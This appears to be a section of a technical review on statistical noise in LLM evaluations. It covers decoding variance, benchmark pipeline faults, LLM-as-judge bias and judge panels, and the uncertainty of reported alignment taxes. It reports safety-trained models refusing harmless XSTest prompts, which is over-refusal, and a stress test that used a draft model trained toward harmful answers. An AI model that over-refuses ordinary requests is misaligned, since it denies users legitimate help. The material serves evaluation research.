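The nine-point figure applies to one small reasoning model on one test. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, and a model with an independent 50% chance of solving each one would have a standard deviation of 9.1 pp in its score. Long answers add to the variation because they contain more points at which one token can replace another. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens, and the other two models only 2,048.

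If the "before" and "after" scores each had a standard deviation of 9.15 pp and their errors were independent, the alignment tax would have a standard deviation of 12.9 pp. Single greedy runs on AIME'24 are therefore a poor way to measure the tax in small reasoning models.

Calculating in FP32, a 32-bit format, reduced the standard deviation to below 0.4 pp in every case in the table. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for single greedy runs, and several runs at a temperature above zero when resources allow. Several runs are better for estimating an alignment tax. FP32 reliably reproduces one response, but the model might have produced a different one with almost the same probability, and a single response doesn't show how much the score depends on which one is produced.

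### A 40-point gap on the same questions

The largest effects of decoding settings come from faults in the test setup. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. The paper that introduced one of them, CyberMetric, specifies a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, but its published code sets none of these and in effect uses greedy decoding.

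On the same 500 questions, the security model Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with greedy decoding and 57.2% with the documented settings. The result changed on 274 questions, which implies that the model gained 237 correct answers and lost 37. The prompt ended with an instruction to answer in the form "ANSWER: X", with a letter in place of X. Under greedy decoding, Primus-Merged often continued the instruction instead of answering. With random sampling, it more often gave a letter in the requested form.

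The rejected responses contained no answer, so better scoring would not have closed this gap. The prompt, the model and the decoding settings together caused it. Removing the "X" from the prompt restored valid answers.

Eight of the ten models moved by 3 pp or less, but two of those scored below 5% under both settings because they could not follow the prompt's format. The other six ranged from a gain of 0.2 pp to a loss of 3.0 pp. The audit gives one score per setting, so some of these small changes may be variation between runs. Mixing the two setups would make an unchanged model appear to change, as with LLaMA-65B on MMLU, and here the apparent gain would be 40 pp.

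Other inference settings caused still larger errors. SecEval limits answers to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The scoring code searched the error messages for answer letters and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. RedSage-Bench stops a response at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 produced one before giving any answer. It scored 0.0% with this rule and 85.9% when allowed to finish.

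Berriche and colleagues found 15 kinds of fault, many of them in scoring. On one task, the harness could parse only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the benchmark excluded the other 998, so it reported a score of 100%. When the researchers ran all the benchmarks with consistent settings and scoring, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one ranking.

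Typical effects were much smaller than the extremes. Changing the extraction rule on RedSage-Bench changed one model's score by 79.7 percentage points, but the median change among affected models was 1.3 points. Counting responses with no readable answer would expose most of the extreme cases.

### Batch size and speculative decoding in safety tests

Rounding can also change whether a model refuses a request. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) sent the same prompts to three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature zero, with batch sizes from 1 to 32. The automatically scored labels changed on 0.51% of safety items and 0.14% of capability items. One reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were refusals that the scoring rule had misread because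 they were worded differently. The corrected rate is about 0.16%.

An extension to 15 models found that safety labels didn't generally change more often than capability labels. Between 0 and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model, with 159 changes towards refusal and 81 away from it. Rounding was responsible in the cases that Kadadekar tested directly. Of 55 items whose labels had changed before, 22 changed again with standard software and none with batch-invariant kernels. These models were all small, so the results don't establish the rate for large ones.

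Speculative decoding speeds up text generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them together. If the main model accepted tokens it would not have chosen itself, an unsafe draft model could make the answers less safe. At temperature zero, the main model should accept only the tokens it ranks as most probable, apart from differences caused by rounding.

The results match that expectation. In Kadadekar's *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), 90.7% of 2,859 responses were identical to the last character with and without a draft model, and only 10 received a different safety label. A more permissive acceptance rule changed the labels of 2 to 4 of 953 items for each pair of models. The strongest test used a draft model that was trained to prefer harmful answers and refused only 2% of harmful requests on its own. All 4,006 responses were identical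 to those produced with the ordinary draft model.

The same work also tested a change of number format, but the null result there is weaker. Switching from FP16 to BF16 changed roughly half of the responses but moved no safety rate by more than 2.7 pp. Kadadekar reports that every rate passed a test for equivalence within 3 pp. A difference of 2.7 pp can pass such a test only if its standard error is below about 0.2 pp, but Kadadekar estimates that the main comparisons could reliably detect only differences of 7 to 8 pp, which implies a much larger standard error. The data make a large effect unlikely, but they don't rule out one the size of a typical alignment tax.

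### Repeated safety tests

Responses to the same request get different safety labels more often at higher sampling temperatures. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 5 to 12% of requests got more than one label across the five seeds at temperature 0, and 13 to 24% did at temperature 1.

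Some of those changes came from the judge, which ran at temperature 1. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 154 requests received five identical responses at temperature zero, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with one request out of 643. The temperature-zero figures differ from the earlier check by Zhou and colleagues, in which five repeats changed no safety labels in two larger commercial models.

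Unstable labels have a limited effect on the average score. At temperature 1, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share of requests with unstable labels, at 23.6% (207 of 876). Even if each of these labels were a coin toss between safe and unsafe, the overall rate would have a standard deviation of only √(207 × 0.25)/876, or 0.8 pp. The choice of requests contributes more, about 1.4 pp for a refusal rate near 80%.

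*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) argues that tests with few runs hide important differences between models. With three runs on each of 90 prompts at temperature zero, Gemma 3N E4B scored 97.8% and GPT-OSS-20B scored 98.9%. With 100 runs per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time.

The number of runs can't explain most of that contrast, because extra runs make an average more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it. The three-run test gave half credit for responses that neither refused clearly nor gave harmful details. Applying the same credit to the labels from the 100-run test gives Gemma 87.6% and GPT-OSS 92.4%, still well below their three-run scores. Some other difference in scoring or procedure probably accounts for the rest.

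The failure rates also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Counting only harmful responses gives 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS, most of whose failures were incoherent text. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 lowered GPT-OSS's failure rate from about 8% to 3% and barely changed the rates of the other three models, so a higher temperature doesn't always make a model look less safe.

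### What one safe answer shows

If a model gives a harmful answer to a request with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no harmful answer in k attempts is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 1% of the time, a single attempt misses the failure 99% of the time, and even 100 attempts miss it 37% of the time. If 100,000 users each sent that request once, the model would still give about 1,000 harmful answers.

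The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test produces no failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, the limit is 95% after one safe answer, about 3% after 100, and about 0.1% after 3,000. For more than about 30 attempts, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

A benchmark with one answer to each of 1,000 different requests can estimate the average failure rate well. But one answer gives little information about how often the model fails on a particular request, which matters if someone can send the same request repeatedly.

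The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent. At temperature zero, 100 responses may be nearly identical, in which case they give much less information than 100 independent samples. Broadwater acknowledges that correlated responses would make the stated uncertainty too small. A test at temperature zero also doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate at temperature 1, even with thousands of runs.

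### When more runs help

For a test with n independent questions and k independent runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √(B/n + W/(nk))

B is the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and W is the average variance between runs of the same question. Extra runs reduce only the term that contains W.

If B = 0.12 and W = 0.04 in the earlier example of 80% accuracy on 300 questions, one run gives the same standard error as before, 2.3 pp. Ten runs reduce it to 2.0 pp. More runs would barely reduce it further, and adding new questions would help more.

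Extra runs are more useful for measuring an alignment tax when both models answer the same questions. If safety training lowered the chance of success equally on every question, the between-question variance B would cancel, and the standard error of the tax would be √(2 × 0.04/300), or 1.6 pp, with one run of each model and 0.5 pp with ten. In practice, training affects some questions more than others, so extra runs would reduce the error by less.

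More runs don't correct the bias from a stop sequence that cuts off every answer, a judge that consistently scores partial help as refusal, or a temperature that suits only one of the two models. An evaluator planning ten runs could do five at each of two reasonable temperatures. The difference between the two averages would give some indication of how much the tax depends on temperature, which ten runs at one temperature can't provide. Neither plan measures the variation between training runs.

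## How far the choice of judge moves safety scores

Rewording a judge's instructions changed one model's measured harmful-response rate from 13.3% to 37.5%. The rate changed less for most models in that experiment, and copyright requests probably caused most of the change. Judge models also differ in how much safer they rate one model than another, and adding test items doesn't remove the resulting error.

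### From judge errors to a reported rate

A judge makes a false positive when it labels a harmless response harmful, and a false negative when it labels a harmful response harmless. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. If h is the true harmful-response rate, the reported rate r will on average be

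r = h · Se + (1 − h)(1 − Sp)

Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 100 responses, it would on average catch 8.5 of the 10 harmful ones and wrongly flag 4.5 of the 90 harmless ones, so the reported rate would be 13%. The rate is too high because harmless responses are so much more common that false positives outnumber missed cases, even with a low false-positive rate. For a model that never gave a harmful response, the same judge would produce a reported rate of 5%.

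In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in disease screening. It solves the equation for the true rate:

h = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.13 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.08/0.80, or 10%. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

If safety training lowered the true rate from 10% to 2%, the rate measured by the same judge would fall from 13% to 6.6%. The measured improvement would be 6.4 pp instead of 8 pp, which is the true improvement multiplied by J. This relation holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. Suppose the trained model often explains why a request is dangerous, and the judge mistakes enough of these explanations for harmful advice that its specificity drops to 90%. The measured rate after training would then be 11.5%,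 an improvement of only 1.5 pp. Correcting that rate with the original sensitivity and specificity would give 8.1%, about four times the true rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the bias from this kind of shared correction grows as J falls. On biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those of Gemma 3 12B. Sharing a correction between the two models could produce a confident estimate that put the wrong model ahead. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J and its uncertainty for each model before relying on a corrected comparison.

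The correction also adds random error, because researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels. In the first example, suppose the benchmark had 400 responses, and people had separately labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones to check the judge. The standard error would be 1.7 pp for the raw rate of 13% and about 3.3 pp for the corrected rate of 10%. The raw rate is also 3 pp too high, so the two rates have about the same typical total error. With this few human labels, the main benefit of the correction is a standard error that better reflects the total uncertainty.

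### Twelve prompts for one judge model

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Xinran Zhang, April 2026) measures how much the judge's instructions affect safety scores. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench once, at temperature zero. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled the same responses under each of 12 prompts.

Zhang wrote 12 judge prompts, three for each combination of structure and framing. Half told the judge to break the response into individual claims and assess each one, and the other half asked for one overall verdict. Within each structure, half the prompts gave the judge an expert persona and the rest simply described the task. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in question.

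The standard deviations below follow from the published rates.

| Model tested | Lowest and highest harmful rate | Largest swing from rewording alone | Standard deviation across 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% to 37.5% | 20.1 pp | 8.8 pp |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% to 26.6% | 14.6 pp | 6.1 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% to 21.9% | 13.9 pp | 6.1 pp |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% to 17.7% | 10.7 pp | 4.8 pp |
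| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% to 4.2% | 3.6 pp | 1.6 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% to 5.2% | 2.1 pp | 0.7 pp |

Most of the variation came from rewording alone. For DeepSeek V3, about four-fifths of the variance lay between versions with the same structure and framing. DeepSeek's harmful rate was 20.3% with the judge instruction "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". The difference is hard to explain from the wording. Zhang's third version was the strictest or tied for strictest in every combination for five of the six models.

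The effect was very uneven across types of harm. On copyright requests, such as those for the text of a protected book, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 pp between prompts. The next largest swings were 5.4 pp for misinformation and 4.3 pp for chemical and biological harms. The rate did not vary for harassment because the judge labelled no response to those 25 requests harmful under any prompt.

Copyright requests made up 100 of the 400 items, so their 39.6 pp swing accounts for about 10 pp of the 12 pp variation in the average rate over the six models. This split is approximate because the published category averages imply a somewhat lower overall rate than the results for individual prompts. It still suggests that the average rate would vary by only a few points on a benchmark without copyright requests. People also disagree about copyright, including when a close paraphrase becomes a copy,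 and none of the prompts defined that boundary.

The order of the models was more stable than their rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest, although it tied with GPT-4.1 under one. The order changed mostly in the middle of the ranking. GLM-5's measured harmful rate was 2 to 7 pp higher than Sonnet 4.6's under every prompt that asked for claim-by-claim assessment, but nearly equal under most of the others. Sonnet was also judging its own responses in that comparison. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of these two models differed between prompts in 83.6% of the samples.

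Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate, or whether DeepSeek V3's true rate is closer to 37.5% or 13.3%.

### Three judges on AILuminate

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The test used 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, which also funded the work. Three judge models each labelled every item as safe or unsafe eight times under every combination of five prompts and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

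Messing then divided the variance of the average safety score among its sources, using a type of statistical model long used in educational testing. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items, and 12.4% from prompts that affected the judges differently.

An earlier version of the analysis reports an almost identical figure, 43.9%, for the share of variance in individual labels that came from disagreement about particular items, which was the largest share. Such disagreements partly cancel when the score averages 141 items, but a judge that is stricter overall shifts the average by the full amount. Overall strictness can therefore dominate the error in the average even when its effect on individual labels is small.

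Messing and Zhang both reworded the judge's instructions, so the two studies can't be reconciled by supposing that Messing reworded the requests to the tested model instead. The 50,760 calls are exactly the number of combinations of items, judges, prompts, temperatures and repeats, which leaves none for collecting new responses from a tested model.

The prompts explain part of the difference. Messing deliberately used close paraphrases and describes the resulting estimate of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound. Zhang's prompts also differed in structure and persona. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most of Zhang's variation came from prompts with the same structure and persona.

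A second reason is that Zhang used one judge. If a wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, its average effect over both may be close to zero. In Messing's model, this is an interaction between prompt and judge. With a single judge, these opposite effects can't cancel out, and the experiment can't separate the interaction from the prompt's own effect. The right comparison for Zhang's result is therefore closer to 13% than to 0.5%.

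The items also differed. The judges rated 94% of the AILuminate items safe and were unanimous on most, so there were few borderline cases where a prompt could change the rating. HarmBench, by contrast, has a large group of contested copyright cases. Prompt wording could also move scores by the same number of points in two experiments but account for a much smaller share of the variance in the one whose judges differ more.

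Zhang's supplementary data allow a rough comparison of judges with the prompts held fixed. GLM-5 applied four of the 12 prompts and labelled 14.2% of responses harmful on average, while Sonnet 4.6 labelled about 17.0% harmful with the same four. MiniMax M2 applied another four and averaged 8.6%, against about 11.6% for Sonnet. In this experiment, changing the judge therefore moved the average by about 3 percentage points, whereas changing Sonnet's prompt moved it by up to 12.

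The two results don't contradict each other, but neither percentage applies to other benchmarks. Messing's 43.8% comes from only three judges. Even if they are representative of judges in general and their effects are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from three values has a 95% interval from about half to six times the estimate. A laboratory would have to measure both effects with its own items and candidate judges. Ignoring them is risky, since in Messing's data, ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge, one prompt and one temperature contained the overall average only 80% of the time.

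### An error that more test items cannot reduce

Strictness that a judge applies equally to two models cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the extent to which the judge favours one of the models more than other judges would. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, wrote the error variance of a model's score, relative to other models tested in the same way, as

σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

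The letter s stands for the tested system, i for the item, j for the judge and r for the repeated run, and each n is a count. The first term reflects items that suit some systems better than others, and more items reduce it. The second, σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ, is the interaction between system and judge. It is divided by the number of judges but not the number of items, so it stays the same as a benchmark grows, while every other term approaches zero.

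If the interaction has a standard deviation of 2 pp for each model's harmful-response rate, the difference between two models scored by one judge has a standard error of at least √2 × 2, or 2.8 pp, however many requests the benchmark contains. Using four judges would halve that minimum to 1.4 pp.

Anand estimated these terms from 350,000 judgments of general answer quality. In the main experiment, nine judges scored responses from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt settings each) from 0 to 5. With one judge and 30 questions from the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, two systems had to differ by 0.63 points before the gap could be distinguished from error. With all 80 questions, they still had to differ by 0.54 points. Anand also found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench. Converted to the same scale, their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were smaller than the detectable difference.

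The nine judges included an old model and a deliberately weak one, which inflated the disagreement, so Anand bases the main conclusions on six current models. If one judge scored unlimited items, the share of variance in MT-Bench scores that reflects real differences between systems would be 0.60 based on the nine judges and 0.80 based on the six. Statisticians often ask for at least 0.8. With one current judge, MT-Bench fell just short of that before rounding, while the other three question sets passed.

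The scoring method made at least as much difference. On matched material, replacing Anand's general scoring instructions with MT-Bench's own, which include a ten-point scale and some reference answers, raised the share from 0.62 to 0.80. It rose to 0.99 when the judges picked the better of two responses. That experiment was small, but even the lower end of its interval, 0.93, was above every result for scoring responses one at a time with those instructions. However, a system won pairwise comparisons 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so evaluators need to run every comparison in both orders.

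The formula also applies to safety scores, but Anand's numbers don't, because they measure disagreement about quality rather than harmfulness. Zhang's experiment gives some idea of the size of the effect if its 12 prompts are treated as different judges. DeepSeek V3 had a higher harmful rate than GLM-5 under every prompt, but the gap ranged from 5.0 to 15.3 pp, with a standard deviation of 3.6 pp. If the prompt had affected the two models independently, the standard deviation would have been 10.7 pp. Subtracting the scores therefore cancelled about two-thirds of the effect, but the remaining 3.6 pp was still larger than many reported differences. For two versions of one model, the amount that remains depends on how much safety training changes the borderline responses, where judges disagree most.

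### Judge panels

Evaluators can reduce this error by using several judges, but the cost rises with the size of the panel if every judge labels every response. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns judges to responses in rotation, so that each judge scores an equal share. This costs about the same as using one judge, and the judges' differences in strictness cancel out. In a test on MT-Bench with five judge calls per question, a single randomly chosen judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of trials. Rotation reduced this to 20%.

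Their results on MindEval, a mental health benchmark whose score includes safety, show that changes in strictness aren't the only problem. Four of the five judges ranked the five models in the same order. But even among those four, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from 1.3 points on a 1-to-5 scale with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to 3.1 points with Claude as the judge. Either of these two judges would be adequate for ranking the models, but they give very different estimates of how much safer one model is than another.

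Asking one judge repeatedly doesn't have the same benefit as asking several. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of similarly good answers to general questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and it took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Even after 50 runs, the two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of the questions.

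A panel also provides less independent evidence than its size suggests, because judges tend to make mistakes on the same items. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51, and that shared errors remained when the judges differed in model family, prompt style or training seed.

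Mixing model families can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of judge model and prompt to check product data for online shops. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 combinations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was more accurate than any single member. These figures don't come from a test of harmful responses, so a safety panel could be worth more or fewer independent votes.

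### Agreement, accuracy and human labels

Judges can agree and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on less than one item. Averaging scores across a panel does not remove a bias that all the judges share. Such a bias therefore remains in the final score of Zhu and colleagues, who define each judge's bias relative to the panel average.

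Disagreement is still useful for finding doubtful labels. In another of Messing's tests, nine people judged which of two countries each of 50 responses favoured, and three judge models did the same under various settings. The models matched the human majority every time on the third of responses where their labels varied least, but only 54.6% of the time on the third where they varied most. Each third contained only about 17 responses, so the perfect result doesn't show that agreement among judges is always reliable. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave an accuracy of about 80%, while single configurations ranged from 66% to 84%.

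Sometimes judges disagree because they apply different definitions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared several judges on six safety criteria. The judges were fairly close on violence, but in a category that included advice in regulated fields, Claude Haiku labelled most responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Whether it should is a policy choice, and a hospital and a general chatbot provider might reasonably choose differently. Averaging Haiku's labels with those of a more permissive judge would produce a score that matches neither policy.

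Human labels can show whether a judge applies the intended definition, provided the labellers have agreed on one. Researchers can use them to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and so tell whether safety training changed the model's behaviour or the judge's errors. Human labels can also reveal mistakes that all the judges share, which comparing the judges with each other cannot.

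Human raters disagree too. Agreement among the nine individual raters in Messing's test was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38, where 1 is perfect), although their combined ratings were fairly reliable. Some responses may have no settled label. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, separates disputed cases and calculates unsafe rates only from the rest. The rates for its four models ranged from 11.1% to 28.4%. Excluding disputed cases makes the labels cleaner but can hide a large uncertainty. If 180 of 1,000 responses were unsafe, 720 safe and 100 disputed, the published rate would be 20%, but the rate over all responses could be from 18% to 28%.

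People should label a random sample of responses as well as those the judges disagree on. Checking only the disagreements would miss errors the judges share and make the judges look less accurate than they are. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful and people label 200 at random. About 190 will be harmless, enough to estimate a judge's specificity of 95% with a standard error of 1.6 pp. Only about 10 will be harmful, so a sensitivity of 85% would have a standard error of 11 pp. The error in specificity would still add more to the standard uncertainty of the corrected rate, about 1.9 pp compared with 0.7 pp for sensitivity, because so few responses are harmful.

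## Whether reported alignment taxes exceed their uncertainty

Some reported alignment taxes are far too large to be due to chance. Safety training has lowered small reasoning models' scores by 15 to 71 percentage points on mathematics tests of 500 questions or more. Most taxes below about 5 points can't be distinguished from noise or confirmed as real, because papers usually report two scores without an interval for the difference, and the scores appear to come from one training run and one configuration. Even for the largest losses, it is often unclear how much of the drop is due to lost ability rather than missing or refused answers.

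### The reported figures

Early measurements of the alignment tax included both losses and gains in capability. InstructGPT lost accuracy on several public datasets. According to Canale's summary, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that training on human feedback reduced capability in models below about 10 billion parameters but improved it in models of 13 and 52 billion. Those tests included no solved examples in the prompt, which disadvantages models trained only to predict text. Part of the gain may therefore come from the prompt format, although that would not explain the small models' losses. Canale also describes work by Lin and colleagues in which the tax behaved like forgetting, and averaging model weights reduced it.

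The table lists alignment taxes from four papers published in 2026. Where a paper doesn't state the number of items, the table gives the size of the public test or the number that the published percentages imply.

| Source | Model and training | Benchmark (items) | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Safety Tax* | s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal data | MATH-500 (500) | 81.4% | 10.2% | 71.2 pp |
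| *Mitigating Safety Tax* | s1.1-7B, STAR-1 data | MATH-500 (500) | 81.4% | 54.3% | 27.1 pp |
| *SAVeR²* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, STAR-1 data | MATH-500 (500) | 92.8% | 90.4% | 2.4 pp |
| *SAVeR²* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SAVeR² method | LiveCodeBench (166) | 39.8% | 33.7% | 6.0 pp |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | IFEval (541) | 64.3% | 57.3% | 7.0 pp |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | MMLU (1,400) | 73.5% | 72.0% | 1.5 pp |
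| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | SimpleQA (4,326) | 3.3% | 0.8% | 2.5 pp |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9-billion-parameter model, texts about well-behaved AI | ARC-Easy (2,376) | 85% | 74% | 11 pp |

DirectRefusal, a dataset from the 2025 paper *Safety Tax* by Huang and colleagues, pairs harmful requests with short, fixed reasoning and a refusal. STAR-1 uses longer reasoning based on written safety policies. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. LiveCodeBench consists of competitive programming problems.

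Average losses over several benchmarks are usually smaller than the largest individual losses. On four reasoning tests, s1.1-7B's average fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with DirectRefusal, to 40.7% with STAR-1 and to 21.1% with a third dataset, R1-ACT. In *SAVeR²*, seven kinds of safety training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average over five tests by 0.7 to 5.6 pp. *Alignment Pretraining* reports an average loss of 2 to 4 pp over seven tests. Its individual scores give a worst-case loss of 4.6 pp. The reported maximum is lower because the paper rounds the averages to whole percentages before comparing them.

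Readers can easily mistake a relative change for a tax in percentage points. Sun, Zhang and colleagues summarise each model with an "average gain", the mean of its relative changes on ten safety and capability tests. For the fine-tuned Qwen model in the table, this was 33.91%. One safety score rose from 16.0% to 64.2%, which counts as a gain of 301%, while the loss on IFEval counts as only −11%. The average gain is therefore positive even though the mean of the six capability scores fell by 3.3 pp.

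A fifth paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), makes a claim about preserved capability instead of reporting a tax. It used AI agents to design safety training for small open models and disqualified any method that caused a clear drop on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval.

None of these five papers gives an interval for the before-and-after difference in its main results. Sun, Zhang and colleagues state in their publication checklist that they report no error bars. *SAVeR²* states in its checklist that it does report them, but its capability tables contain only single figures. *Alignment Pretraining* gives standard errors over eight prompt variations for its misalignment rates but none for its capability scores. Among the 2026 papers discussed so far, only Yuan's study of financial filings calculated intervals for the change itself.

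### What subtraction removes

A tax figure might still be trustworthy without an interval if most errors cancelled. To see which errors do, write the score of model m under configuration c as

Y(m, c) = M(m) + C(c) + I(m, c) + e

M is the model's average score over all reasonable configurations. C is the amount by which a configuration raises or lowers every model's score, I is the interaction, and e is random noise. Subtracting the score after training from the score before it gives

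tax = [M(before) − M(after)] + [I(before, c) − I(after, c)] + [e(before) − e(after)]

The shared effect C(c) has disappeared, but the interaction and the noise remain. More test items reduce e but leave I unchanged.

Even the shared effect cancels only if both models are evaluated with the same configuration. If the configuration is c₁ before safety training and c₂ after, the tax also includes C(c₁) − C(c₂). This term can be large when the two scores come from different papers. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 60.4% in *Mitigating Safety Tax* and 89.6% after safety training in the work of Sun, Zhang and colleagues. Subtracting one score from the other would suggest that safety training had improved the model's mathematics by 29 pp.

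### How safety training creates an interaction

Safety training deliberately changes how a model responds, and harnesses are sensitive to several of those changes.

Refusals are the most obvious case. If a trained model refuses 4% of ordinary test questions and would have answered 80% of them correctly, its free-form score falls by 3.2 percentage points, while log-probability scoring might show no loss. In *Mitigating Safety Tax*, s1.1-7B answered every harmless XSTest prompt before training but only about half of them after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1. It often repeated stock phrases from the training data, such as "I should not answer this question". Refusals of risky-sounding requests do not explain the whole tax. The R1-ACT model answered 81% of the harmless prompts, yet its average reasoning loss was more than twice that of the STAR-1 model.

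Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained their models on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their results don't show how often the trained models refused harmless requests. Refusals could account for some of the 7.0 pp loss on IFEval and some of the loss on SimpleQA, where declining to answer doesn't count as correct. Such refusals would make the models less useful to a user, but they wouldn't show that the models had lost an ability.

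A change of answer format can have the same effect, as the 37-point gap between strict and lenient matching in Yuan's study showed.

Length limits are harder to notice. *Mitigating Safety Tax* allowed 5,000 tokens for a model's reasoning and answer together. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, scored 57.4%. s1.1-7B probably scored lower because the limit cut off many of its long answers. If a limit cuts off 10% of answers before training and 14% afterwards, and three-quarters of those answers would have been right, the limit alone creates a tax of 3 pp. Safety training can make responses longer or shorter. They became slightly longer during training in *SAVeR²*, whereas training on DirectRefusal's short reasoning would tend to shorten them.

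After R1-ACT training, s1.1-7B scored only 4.3% on MMLU-Pro. Questions on that test have up to ten options, so random guessing would score at least 10%. If the model's usable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, at most 43% of its responses contained one. The rest may have been refusals, unfinished reasoning or answers that the scorer could not read. The score doesn't distinguish between these, but researchers could do so by reading a sample of responses.

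The effect of the chat template also differs between the "before" and "after" models, mainly when the "before" model has had no instruction training and may score lower with a template than without one.

### The standard error of a paired difference

The noise term can be calculated if both models answered the same questions. For each question, subtract the mark after training from the mark before it. The result is 1 if the answer went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 if it didn't change. Let b be the share of questions that went from right to wrong and c the share that went from wrong to right. The tax is the mean of these differences:

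tax = b − c

The squares of the differences have a mean of b + c, so their variance is b + c − (b − c)². Dividing by the number of questions n and taking the square root gives the paired standard error:

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 questions before safety training and 77% afterwards. If 8% of the answers turned from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the tax is 3 percentage points (pp) and its standard error is √((0.13 − 0.0009)/1,000), or 1.14 pp. An interval of two standard errors on each side of the tax runs from 0.7 to 5.3 pp.

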